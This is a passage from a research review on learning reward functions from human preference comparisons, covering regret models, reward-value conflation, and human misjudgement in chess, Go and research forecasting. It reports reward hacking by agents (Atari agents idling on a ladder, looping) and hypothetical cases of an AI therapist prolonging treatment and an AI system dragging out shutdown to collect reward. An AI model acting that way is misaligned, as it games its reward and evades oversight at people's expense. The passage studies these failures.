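This is manageable on a small grid but not in most realistic tasks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes calculating regret as "exceedingly difficult" in its tasks, which include setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic and giving insulin to simulated patients. In the insulin task, the agent sees 96 continuous measurements at each of 5,760 steps.

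Knox and colleagues avoided repeated planning with a method from Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. It applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of moves, coins and deliveries:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features of a step and $w$ lists what each is worth. For a given policy, the program works out once how much of each feature the agent can expect to collect from each state onwards. These totals are the successor features, $\psi^\pi$. The value of the policy under any candidate reward is then a simple product:

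$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

Suppose a policy takes the van to its destination in 12 plain moves and passes two coins. With the rewards in the study, its value is −12 + 2 + 50 = 40. If the candidate reward function makes a coin worth 5 and the destination 20, the value becomes −12 + 10 + 20 = 18. The program doesn't need to plan again, because the route has not changed.

To estimate $V^*$, the program calculates the value of every policy in a stored collection and takes the highest. This estimate can never exceed the true optimal value, but it may fall well short if no stored policy suits the candidate reward. Barreto and colleagues developed the method for agents that face a series of tasks in the same environment. They proved that an agent that always takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy does at least as well as every policy in the collection, apart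 from a penalty for errors in the estimated values.

For the delivery map, Knox and colleagues generated random reward functions and found the best policy for each, which gave them about 70 policies. They removed any policy that was optimal for the true reward, because a real program would be unlikely to have one. They also replaced the maximum with a smooth average that strongly favours the highest values, so that the program could adjust gradually.

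The method worked on this map, where the reward had only six features, but someone has to choose the features and find a useful set of policies. Learning was also slower than with partial return. The loss repeatedly fell and then spiked, so the researchers kept the reward function with the lowest loss instead of the last one. Hejna and colleagues call such algorithms brittle and think they are unsuitable for anything much more complex than a grid.

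### Learning a policy without calculating values

Hejna and colleagues' own solution, Contrastive Preference Learning, skips the reward function altogether. It uses a variant of reinforcement learning called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The best policy then takes better actions more often instead of always taking the best one, and its probabilities have a simple relationship to the optimal advantage:

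$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha} \qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Since the regret model scores a segment by its optimal advantages, the program can replace each one with the logarithm of a probability. Leaving out the discount factor, the preference model becomes

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{\sigma_2} \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)$$

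The only unknown left is the policy $\pi$, so the program can adjust it directly to fit the preferences. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and a candidate policy in the corridor moves right 90% of the time. It would take each of the two actions in segment A with probability 0.9 and each of those in segment B with probability 0.1. The odds that the labeller prefers A are then $(0.9/0.1)^2$, or 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. If the labeller does prefer A, this policy fits the answer well, and the program never has to work out how far either cell is from the goal.

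A program could instead try to learn the advantages directly, but the numbers it learns might not be the optimal advantages for any reward function. Hejna and colleagues prove that learning a policy avoids this problem because a policy's probabilities always add up to one. Whatever the data, the learned policy is optimal for some reward function. With unlimited preferences that follow the regret model, it is optimal for the labeller's own reward function.

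That second guarantee relies on Knox and colleagues' theorem and has the same condition. The program no longer has to calculate $V^*$, but labellers must still choose as if they knew it. If they consistently prefer a bad action because they think it is the best, the program will learn to take it.

Hejna and colleagues met this condition by design in their main experiments. They used six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, and took their labels from an agent that had already learned to succeed every time. With one comparison for every two segments, their Contrastive Preference Learning method beat the main alternative, which learns a reward function first, on five of the six tasks. When the programs learned from images, with the same kind of data, the two methods did about equally well on most tasks. Contrastive Preference Learning took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and needed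 less than a quarter as many adjustable numbers.

Results with human preferences were mixed. The method was tested on four datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots, each with 100 or 500 human comparisons. It was clearly best on one and roughly level with the best on another. On the other two, it did worse than a method that learns a reward function first, by a wide margin on one of them (48 points against 77). Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels in that dataset may not have followed the regret model, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance.

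Other researchers have since built on this approach. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses the same substitution, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* applies a regret score to language models, on the grounds that people judge behaviour by comparing it with alternatives they imagine.

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that the optimal advantage treats every segment as if an optimal agent had produced it. The beginner in the corridor steps right only three times out of four. When the beginner steps right from cell 2, the optimal advantage is zero, because an expert could finish from cell 3 in four more steps. The beginner will need about eight. Cho and colleagues compare the best possible result with what this agent will probably achieve, so they would give the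 step a regret of about 4. They report better results on simulated robot tasks, but their program needs a record of which policy produced each segment. Their score also contains $V^*$, so a labeller who followed it would have to judge both how well the best agent could do and how well this one will do.

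## Can the learner ignore what people expect to happen next?

Most programs avoid calculating optimal values by assuming that people judge segments by partial return, which doesn't depend on those values. But people still look ahead, as the delivery study showed, and the program then treats their expectations as part of the reward.

Marklund and colleagues showed that this can severely damage the learned reward, even when the labellers' expectations are all correct.

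### How expectations become rewards

Suppose a labeller compares segments of a single step. Both start in state $s_0$. One ends in state $s_1$ and the other in state $s_1'$, and each state has a fixed reward. A labeller who judges by bootstrapped return compares $r(s_0) + V(s_1)$ with $r(s_0) + V(s_1')$. The reward of the shared starting state cancels, so the probability of preferring the first segment is

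$$P = \text{logistic}\left(V(s_1) - V(s_1')\right)$$

The program assumes that the labeller added up the rewards of the states in each segment, including the last one. The starting state cancels here too, which leaves

$$P = \text{logistic}\left(\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1')\right)$$

With unlimited data, the program finds a reward function that reproduces the labeller's probabilities exactly. The difference in learned reward between two states must then equal the difference in value. If a chain of such comparisons links every state to every other, it follows that

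$$\hat r(s) = V(s) + \text{constant}$$

The program has learned how much reward the labeller expects from each state onwards, instead of what the labeller wants. The proof holds for any $V$, accurate or not.

In longer segments, the labeller's expectation counts once, at the end, while the rewards count at every step. The learned reward is then some mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues call this conflation, and define it as follows. A learned reward function $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if there are numbers $c > 0$, $k$ and $\beta$ such that

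$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

The number $\beta$, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. At 1, the learned reward is pure value, as in the single-step case. The formula includes $c$ and $k$ because stretching or shifting a reward function doesn't change which policy has the highest average reward. The researchers admit that learned rewards in real tasks are unlikely to fit this formula exactly, but it lets them calculate how much conflation a task can tolerate.

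### A task with three states

The example has a common state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a large reward of 20. In the common state, the agent can stay or try to leave, and each attempt has a 1% chance of reaching the intermediate state. In the intermediate state, it can stay or move to the goal. From the goal, it always returns to the common state. The task never ends, and the person wants the highest possible average reward per step.

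The best policy is to keep moving. A round trip takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. The worst policy is to go to the intermediate state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it is 1 in the intermediate state instead of −1, which is still only a twentieth of the reward at the goal. Under this learned reward, a round trip earns 21, or 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. An agent trained on it will therefore stay, and will truly earn −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this task. Any learned reward above about 0.2 in the intermediate state would have the same effect.

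Conflation produces this kind of error. In an endless task the total future reward has no limit, so Marklund and colleagues measure value by how far future rewards exceed the best average. By this measure, the intermediate state is worth 18.6 more than the common state, and the goal 19.8 more. The intermediate state has the lowest reward of the three but is almost as valuable as the goal, because the goal is only one step away. A labeller with correct expectations who compares single steps will pass these values on to the program. Staying in the intermediate state then appears to earn 18.6 per step, against 0.38 for a round trip.

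Much weaker conflation has the same effect. At 10%, the learned reward of the intermediate state is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 = 0.96, nearly the same as in the example above. The agent starts to prefer staying once the conflation reaches about 6%. For a large goal reward $M$ and a small chance $\epsilon$ of leaving the common state, the threshold is roughly $1/M + \epsilon$. If the goal reward were 1,000 and the chance of leaving were 0.1%, a conflation of 0.2% would be enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however slight the conflation, the agent ends up with the worst possible average if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

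This matters for any attempt to learn rewards and expectations separately. The researchers think separating them may be possible, but doubt that the separation can be perfect.

### Which tasks are vulnerable

The example depends on how often the agent can visit each state. It can be at the goal for at most one step in 102, but it can spend nearly every step in the intermediate state. An extra point of learned reward in the intermediate state can therefore raise the average about a hundred times as much as an extra point at the goal. If the agent could stay at the goal, it would have no reason to stop in the intermediate state, because the goal has both the highest reward and the highest value.

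Marklund and colleagues conclude that a task is vulnerable when it has two kinds of state. The first kind offers a high reward, but the agent cannot visit these states often. The second kind has a high value but a reward well below average, and the agent can visit these states often. They have proved this only for their three-state task, but expect it to apply more widely.

They imagine an AI therapist that treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one standard treatment, a patient resists a compulsion such as handwashing for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. Suppose a program learns a reward from experts' choices between transcripts of professional therapy. The experts will favour sessions in which the patient resists for a minute, because this is a step towards a cure. But a cured patient leaves, and the AI earns no more reward from them. An AI that maximised the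 learned reward might have the patient repeat the one-minute exercise forever.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that people want to shut down. If the learned reward function rewards each step towards shutdown, the system gets the most reward by taking such steps and never shutting down. Both cases are hypothetical, but similar behaviour has occurred with reward functions that people wrote by hand. In a 1998 experiment that Marklund and colleagues mention, researchers rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to ride around the goal in circles.

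### Stuck on a ladder

Their main example of a learned reward comes from Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined the 2017 method with recordings of an expert player. In one test, they took the reward functions from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three of the nine games, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward function was still being corrected, and the learned reward rose during training while the real score fell sharply.

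One of the three was *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, an agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to make the arrest. Both agents stopped just short of the real reward, at a place where they could keep collecting learned reward.

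The behaviour matches the theory, but human foresight probably did not cause it. In most of these experiments, the labels came from a program that compared clips by the true game score, without accounting for what might happen after a clip ended. The reward functions in the test seem to come from such runs, since the researchers picked the best of several runs for each game and had only one run per game with human labels. Ibarz and colleagues suggest a different cause. The learned rewards were less accurate over short stretches of play than over long ones, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong time.

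The runs with human labels are better evidence. The researchers told the contractors who labelled the clips to judge only the outcome visible in each one, but the contractors did not do so. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. This was meant to encourage exploration, but it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

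In all three games, human labels led to clearly worse scores than the program's labels. Foresight was not the only reason, because the labellers also made simple mistakes in 5–10% of their answers, which did real harm in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In a fourth game, *Beamrider*, human labels led to better scores, probably because the labellers' hints about how to play helped.

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they stopped updating the reward function. When labelling continued, labellers could mark down the new behaviour as soon as it appeared. This is encouraging, but it relies on labellers changing how they judge. The theorem about single steps already assumes unlimited comparisons, so more answers based on the same expectations would not help. A labeller who has watched an agent sit on a ladder for several clips may stop expecting it to fetch the key, and comparisons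 based on that new expectation correct the reward.

### When the same mistake does little harm

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* gives a more reassuring result for labellers who judge by regret. A program designed for labellers who judge by partial return treats the regret labeller's sum of optimal advantages as a sum of rewards, so with ideal data it learns $A^*$ and uses it as the reward function.

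In the corridor, the learned reward would then be 0 for a step right and −2 for a step left. The true reward is −1 for both, so the learned reward is wrong for every step, but the best policy is still to move right. In general, the optimal policies under $A^*$ are exactly those under the true reward. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so the most an agent can get from any state onwards is 0. It can get this by taking the best action each time, so it never gains by accepting a negative reward now to reach a better state later.

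The learned reward can even make training easier. With the true reward, an agent in the corridor has to discover by trial and error that moving right eventually leads to the goal. With $A^*$, each step shows at once whether it was a mistake. Researchers call this reward shaping: adding rewards along the way to help an agent learn faster. The paper shows that $A^*$ is a special case of a safe method of shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. In a deterministic task, it is the true reward plus the change in value:

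$$A^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. This formula also shows why value and advantage have such different effects as rewards, even though both come from looking ahead. When the reward is $V^*$, the agent receives the full value of its position at every step, so it can collect the same reward repeatedly by staying where it is. With $A^*$, it is rewarded only for improving its position. The changes in value around any loop add up to zero, so if the agent goes back to earn the same improvement again, it first loses as much as it gained.

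In the three-state task, where each reward is also measured relative to the best average reward, staying in the intermediate state has an advantage of −1 − 0.19 = −1.19. The agent gains nothing from being close to the goal unless it goes there.

| Reward used in training | Round trip, average per step | Staying in the intermediate state, per step |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.19 | −1 |
| Correct except for paying 1 in the intermediate state | 0.21 | 1 |
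| Value (0 in the common state) | 0.38 | 18.6 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −1.19 |

The kind of reward function a program fits partly determines whether it learns something like value or something like advantage. In a deterministic task, labellers who judge by bootstrapped return give the same answers as labellers who judge by regret when both segments start in the same state. Marklund and colleagues' program gives each state a single reward, so it cannot subtract the value of the state the agent left. A program that gives each action its own reward could represent the advantage, but comparisons of single steps from the same state would not determine it, because adding the same amount to the reward for every action in that state would not change the comparisons.

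Comparisons between segments with different starts contain the missing information, but then it matters whether people take the starting position into account. In the delivery study they did so only partly, with a weight of 0.94 on the end value and −0.53 on the start value. If people judged single steps in the three-state task with these weights, staying in the intermediate state would appear to earn −1 + (0.94 − 0.53) × 18.6 = 6.6 per step, while a round trip would appear to earn 0.34, so the agent would stay. The calculation shows that people's preferences can be closer to the regret model than to partial return and still lead the learner to infer a harmful reward, although one study on one map can't establish how people would weigh values elsewhere.

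### Praise for doing the right thing

Psychologists had already found that people use rewards to comment on actions. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to help train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. On the nine-tile map, the path ran up the left side and along the top to the house in the corner, and the other four tiles were garden. Each person saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1).

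If people expected the dogs to collect as much reward as possible, they should have avoided rewarding walks in circles, but most of them did reward one. This loop takes a dog up the path, along the top, down through the garden and back to the start, with four correct steps and two wrong ones. The feedback for the loop added up to 1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A dog that maximised reward would walk this loop forever and never enter the house. Most of the participants thought that a dog would accept being scolded twice to be praised four times, so they had not assumed that dogs ignore later rewards.

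The researchers concluded that people use praise to tell the learner that an action was correct. This explanation did not fit perfectly, because nearly half the participants rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight days. They gave smaller rewards as the dog improved, but on the last day 24 of them still gave feedback that added up to a positive total over the loop. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), repeated the first experiment with 80 more people, and 71 of them rewarded at least one loop.

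Feedback on whether an action is correct is close to an advantage, but the zero point is different. The optimal advantage of a correct action is 0, so if the dog were rewarded with advantages, its four correct steps would add nothing, its two wrong steps would reduce its total reward, and the loop would always have a negative total. People gave positive rewards for correct steps, which made the loop's total positive.

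### The missing zero point

These participants chose their own zero point, but comparisons don't determine one, so a program may learn the optimal advantage plus an arbitrary constant. If the constant is 1.5, a step right in the corridor gives a reward of 1.5 and a step left gives −0.5. Stepping right and back again gives a total of 1, so the agent can get more reward by pacing back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. When a task should continue, a constant that is too low makes the agent end it as soon as it can.

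*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* identifies this as the main danger of the mistake. Its remedy, which also helped partial return in the delivery study, is to have the labeller also compare segments that continue past the end of the task, where the agent rests and every further step has a reward of 0. Suppose one segment in the corridor goes from cell 2 to cell 4, and another goes from cell 6 to the goal and then rests for a step. Neither contains a mistake, so a labeller who judges by regret is equally likely to prefer either. If the learned reward for each correct step is a constant $c$, the learned partial returns are $2c$ and $c$. These are equal only if $c$ is 0, which is the right zero point.

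The researchers tested this on 30 random grid tasks, using preference labels from a program that applied the regret model exactly. Without the resting steps, agents trained on the learned advantage as a reward did poorly. Adding the steps greatly improved their results, except with the smallest set, which had 300 preferences. Adding them also moved the learned advantage of the best actions closer to 0, but not all the way.

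The remaining errors matter most when they give a loop a positive total reward, because the agent can then collect unlimited reward by never finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always try to finish, whether or not it should. In 1,080 runs on small grids, the researchers compared training an agent on the learned advantages as rewards with taking the action that had the highest learned advantage in each state. The two methods did equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the highest total of any loop correctly predicted which method would do better.

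Taking the action with the highest number avoids the problem, because adding the same constant to every action's number doesn't change which is highest. It also needs no further training. In another test, on 100 grids with 100,000 preferences each, agents learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward, but choosing the highest number did even better. This shortcut is correct only if labellers judge by regret. Under partial return the numbers would be rewards, and an agent that always took the highest immediate reward would ignore later rewards and so walk to the taxi rank on a Sunday.

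These results may help explain why the usual method works as well as it does, including, the researchers argue, in training language models. The researchers still advise against relying on it. The learned reward often contained an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing the task, even with the resting steps and with labellers who knew every optimal value exactly.

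## How accurate are people's estimates of the best achievable outcome?

The delivery study showed that people look ahead, but not how accurately. To measure accuracy, researchers need tasks where they know the best achievable outcome or can find out afterwards which option did better. They have used board games, small planning puzzles and forecasts about research. Participants in these studies chose moves, predicted results or rated proposals. None of the studies measured preference labels used to train a reward function, so any conclusion about labellers is an inference.

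### Chess endgames with known answers

Nobody can calculate the true value of most chess positions, but computers have solved every position with six pieces or fewer. A program starts from positions where the game is over and works backwards, recording whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly. The result, called a tablebase, is in effect an exact table of $V^*$.

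Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase to check endgame moves from about 200 million amateur games on an internet server and a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a blunder is an action with a negative optimal advantage. Excluding positions that were already lost left 24.6 million amateur moves and 880,000 tournament moves. They concentrated on amateur games in which each player had three minutes in total. This allows a few seconds per move, about as long as the labellers in the 2017 experiments took to compare two clips.

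The blunder rate depended mainly on the position. The simplest measure of danger is the share of legal moves that are blunders, $\beta$. If a player is $c$ times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, the chance of a blunder is

$$P(\text{blunder}) = \frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\beta}$$

This formula fitted the data quite well with $c$ at about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players, which implies roughly these blunder rates:

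| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |

Both groups did far better than chance. But in the most dangerous positions, even the top players gave away a win or a draw about once in twelve moves, even though the positions had at most six pieces and textbooks cover endgames at length.

Skill and time mattered less than Anderson and colleagues had expected. Among the amateurs, raising the share of available moves that were blunders by 20 percentage points increased mistakes more than lowering a player's rating by 600 points, a gap so large that the stronger player almost always wins. Players blundered much more often with less than about ten seconds left, but extra time beyond that made little difference. The researchers also trained programs to identify blunders in a set of moves, half of which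 were blunders. A program given only the position was right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for one given only the players' ratings and 53% for one given only the time left. Adding ratings and time to the first program did not improve it. Ratings were more useful when the researchers compared players in exactly the same position, where a program using them was right 62% of the time.

If labelling is similar, a labeller's general expertise is a weak guide to whether a particular answer is right. The difficulty of the question would be a better guide, but tablebases for measuring it exist only for solved games.

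### Errors grow with distance

A tablebase also shows how many turns a forced win will take. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2026) used this number to measure a move's complexity in a study of hundreds of millions of moves by experienced players, according to *Decision-Making Lessons from Online Chess*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. An earlier version of the paper (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022) reported that players chose winning moves less often when the moves were more complex, and chose bad moves more often when the resulting loss was further off. A preference for quick wins could also lead players to favour the shorter ones, but the researchers' experiment confirmed that complexity makes people misjudge how good an option is.

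The blog post *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010) gives an extreme case, based on a game between the grandmasters Viswanathan Anand and Veselin Topalov. White can force checkmate in 99 moves, but only by first moving the king one square sideways. The writer doubted that a human would find even that first move.

These results do not fit the regret model's account of error, in which the chance of a wrong answer depends only on how much the two segments differ in regret. In the tablebase, every forced win has the same value, so throwing one away adds the same regret whether checkmate is three turns away or thirty. Yet people are more likely to miss the distant one.

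One reason is that people search only a few moves ahead. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns. They fitted a planning model to each person's moves. The model quickly estimates how good a position is by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, though it sometimes misses one. It searches through possible moves and replies, dropping those that seem poor. It matched people's choices best when it searched four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves. This is probably an overestimate of how far people look ahead, because the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled, and a version that stopped earlier gave lower figures.

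Thirty people then played over five sessions, and their ratings rose by about 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. The players' quick estimates did not improve. Their correlation with the true values of positions was about 0.53 in the first session (1 would be perfect) and fell slightly afterwards. Among users of a mobile version of the game, the correlation started lower, at 0.48, but rose with practice.

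In another experiment, people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, they planned further ahead but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

### Mistakes that do not average out

A program can cancel out people's random errors by collecting more answers, but not systematic errors, where most people are wrong in the same direction. The studies found both kinds. A player may overlook a pattern on one move and notice it on the next, and the four-in-a-row model treats such lapses as random errors.

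Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, found that people made a systematic error in a planning puzzle. Forty-six volunteers moved between six states by pressing one of two buttons. Each move won or lost a known amount, and the volunteers had to plan sequences of two to eight moves. They found the best sequence less often as the number of moves increased, with 256 possible sequences at eight moves.

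Some moves incurred a large loss but made a later gain of 140 possible. The loss was 70 for one group, 100 for another and 140 for the third, so taking the loss to reach the gain was worth 70, 40 or nothing overall. People tended to stop thinking about a sequence of moves as soon as it reached the large loss, and so missed the gain that followed. Stopping there saves effort, and it cost the third group nothing. But the other two groups were just as likely to do it, even though it lost them money. Huys and colleagues found that people disliked losses about 1.4 times as much as they liked gains, but that this did not explain the result. A model in which people examined every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their choices, and the best model, which included stopping at losses, predicted 91%.

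A labeller with this habit would undervalue any segment that ends just after a necessary sacrifice.

The volunteers made another systematic error, similar to conflating reward and value. One state usually led to the gain of 140, and people correctly moved there about 90% of the time when they had at least two moves left. With only one move left, they could not reach the gain, and moving to that state lost 20 while the alternative won 20. They still moved there on about 40% of such trials, apparently because they had become attached to the state for what it usually led to.

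Expertise can introduce systematic errors. Anderson and colleagues found that stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones in several of the most common chess endgames. In their examples, the player had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up. The researchers do not explain the pattern, but the stronger players may have learned a rule that works in most positions and fails in these.

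The history of Go suggests that a whole profession can share such errors. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a program that plays better than any human to evaluate 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Scientific American reported that the quality of the professionals' decisions stayed much the same for 66 years. It began to rise after the program AlphaGo beat the leading players in 2016 and 2017. Professionals also started playing new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good decisions than familiar ones.

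Go is not solved, so the program's evaluations only approximate the true values. Still, if the professionals' errors had been purely random, seeing a better player's moves should not have helped much. The improvement suggests that they had shared some mistaken beliefs about which positions were good, and that asking more professionals during those 66 years would have produced the same answers.

### Predicting which research will succeed

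Much of the work that people want from AI systems has no known optimum, but people can sometimes check which of two options did better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from published AI papers. The two ideas in each pair had the same goal, such as getting a language model to break its safety rules, and the papers reported which idea had scored better on a set of standard tests. The researchers asked people to predict the winner without seeing the results.

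Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on the topic they were judging, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each answer. The majority vote of the five experts picked the winner in 48.9% of the 45 pairs, about the same as tossing a coin. With so few pairs, luck alone could move this figure by about 15 percentage points either way, so the experts may have had some skill. When Wen and colleagues selected the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers, the score was still only 60%.

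The researchers also trained a language model on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. It was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) also reached 77% on a similar task, using a much smaller model trained on outcomes, in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. The descriptions of the ideas therefore contained useful clues that the experts missed or misread. At least one of the experts' errors was systematic, as they often chose the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one.

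### Agreement is not accuracy

The experts' answers looked more reliable when the researchers compared them with each other, but the experts agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance. Each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which is close to the rate at which reviewers for a leading AI conference agree on which papers to accept. However, the majority includes the expert's own vote, so even five people tossing coins would each agree with it about 69% of the time.

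Even real agreement shows only that people are answering in the same way. If five labellers each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 68% of the time. If they all rely on the same rule of thumb, they will agree on every answer, but the majority will be right only 60% of the time. On questions where most people are misled, voting among independent labellers makes the result worse. If each of the five has a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right only 32% of the time.

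Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured agreement but could not measure accuracy. Their benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the correct answer for each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only the preferences that the researchers described as strong. Even after this process, Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best language model they tested agreed 60% of the time.

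The discussions may have raised agreement because somebody pointed out a real flaw in a proposal, or because the most confident person persuaded the others. Nobody can tell which without carrying out the proposed research. For the same reason, the model's lower score shows that its preferences differ from the researchers', but it doesn't show that the model is worse at predicting which proposals will work. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

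### Is it easier to choose between two options?

A labeller only has to compare two segments, which should be easier than finding the best possible one. The chess data give a rough idea of how much easier. Suppose a position has 20 legal moves and only one of them is sound. By the formula above, an amateur would find it 44% of the time and a top player 84%. If they had to choose between the sound move and one of the blunders, and the odds of 15 to 1 and 100 to 1 still applied, the amateur would be right 94% of the time and the top player 99%. This is an extrapolation, because the players were choosing from all their legal moves, but it shows how someone who usually cannot find the best move could still give mostly correct comparisons.

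The advantage is greatest when one option is clearly bad. The research experts also chose between only two options, but both ideas came from published papers on the same problem, and the experts did no better than chance. A labeller comparing two segments from an unskilled agent will often see an obvious mistake in one of them. If the agent becomes more skilled than the labeller, the labeller may be unable to judge the differences that remain.

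Comparing segments from different situations is also harder than comparing two moves in the same position. Anderson and colleagues tested something similar with an online quiz for chess players. Each question showed two endgame positions from different games, with the players' ratings and the time they had left. White had blundered in one of them, and people had to pick which. They were right in 69% of about 6,000 answers, while a simple program that relied mostly on the share of blunders among the legal moves was right 79% of the time. However, the people were predicting a mistake rather than judging a move they had seen.

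The four-in-a-row study collected something closer to a preference label. Forty people each saw 84 positions, each with two possible moves, and clicked on the move they preferred. Van Opheusden and colleagues predicted these choices with the model they had fitted to each person's earlier games, including that person's typical mistakes. The model was right only 58.6% of the time, but it did better than a model that always chose the objectively better move. The second model was at a disadvantage because in half the questions both moves led to the same result with perfect play, so it had to guess. The regret model has the same limitation. It gives each of two equally good moves a 50% chance, even when a person's mistaken estimates lead them to prefer one consistently.

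## What do wrong estimates do to the learned reward?

A program that fits the regret model calculates the true optimal values and assumes that the labeller used them too. If the labeller used different values, the program can match their choices only by changing the reward function, so the labeller's mistake distorts the learned reward.

A labeller can be wrong about the world, for example about where a path leads, or about how well the agent will act after the clip ends.

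### A false belief about the corridor

Suppose the labeller still wants the agent to reach the goal in cell 7 quickly, but wrongly believes that stepping left from cell 0 also leads to the goal. A wall blocks that step, so an agent that tries it stays in cell 0.

On the labeller's map, cell 0 is one step from the goal, cell 2 is three steps away going left, and cell 4 is three steps away going right. Segment A, which moves right from cell 2 to cell 4, seems to take two steps without getting any closer, so the labeller gives it a regret of 2. Segment B, which moves left from cell 2 to cell 0, seems perfect, with a regret of 0. The labeller will therefore prefer B 88% of the time. With the right map, they would have preferred A 98% of the time.

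A program whose model includes the wall needs a reward function that makes walking to the wall the best choice from cell 2. Giving −1 for every step doesn't work, because B then wastes four steps. A reward function fits the choices perfectly if it gives 0 for pushing against the wall in cell 0, 0 for the last step into the goal, and −1 for every other step. An agent in cell 0 then does best by pushing against the wall forever, for a total of 0.

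| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimal value | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Value the labeller believes | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Optimal value under the learned reward | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The learned values are all exactly 1 higher than the labeller's, so the differences between cells and the regret of every segment are the same. Because of the labeller's false belief, the learned reward function gives a reward for standing at the wall.

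An agent trained on this reward will walk from cell 2 to the wall and push against it forever, because no other behaviour earns more of the learned reward. This earns it a true reward of −1 per step. The labeller would have set off in the same direction but turned round after hitting the wall.

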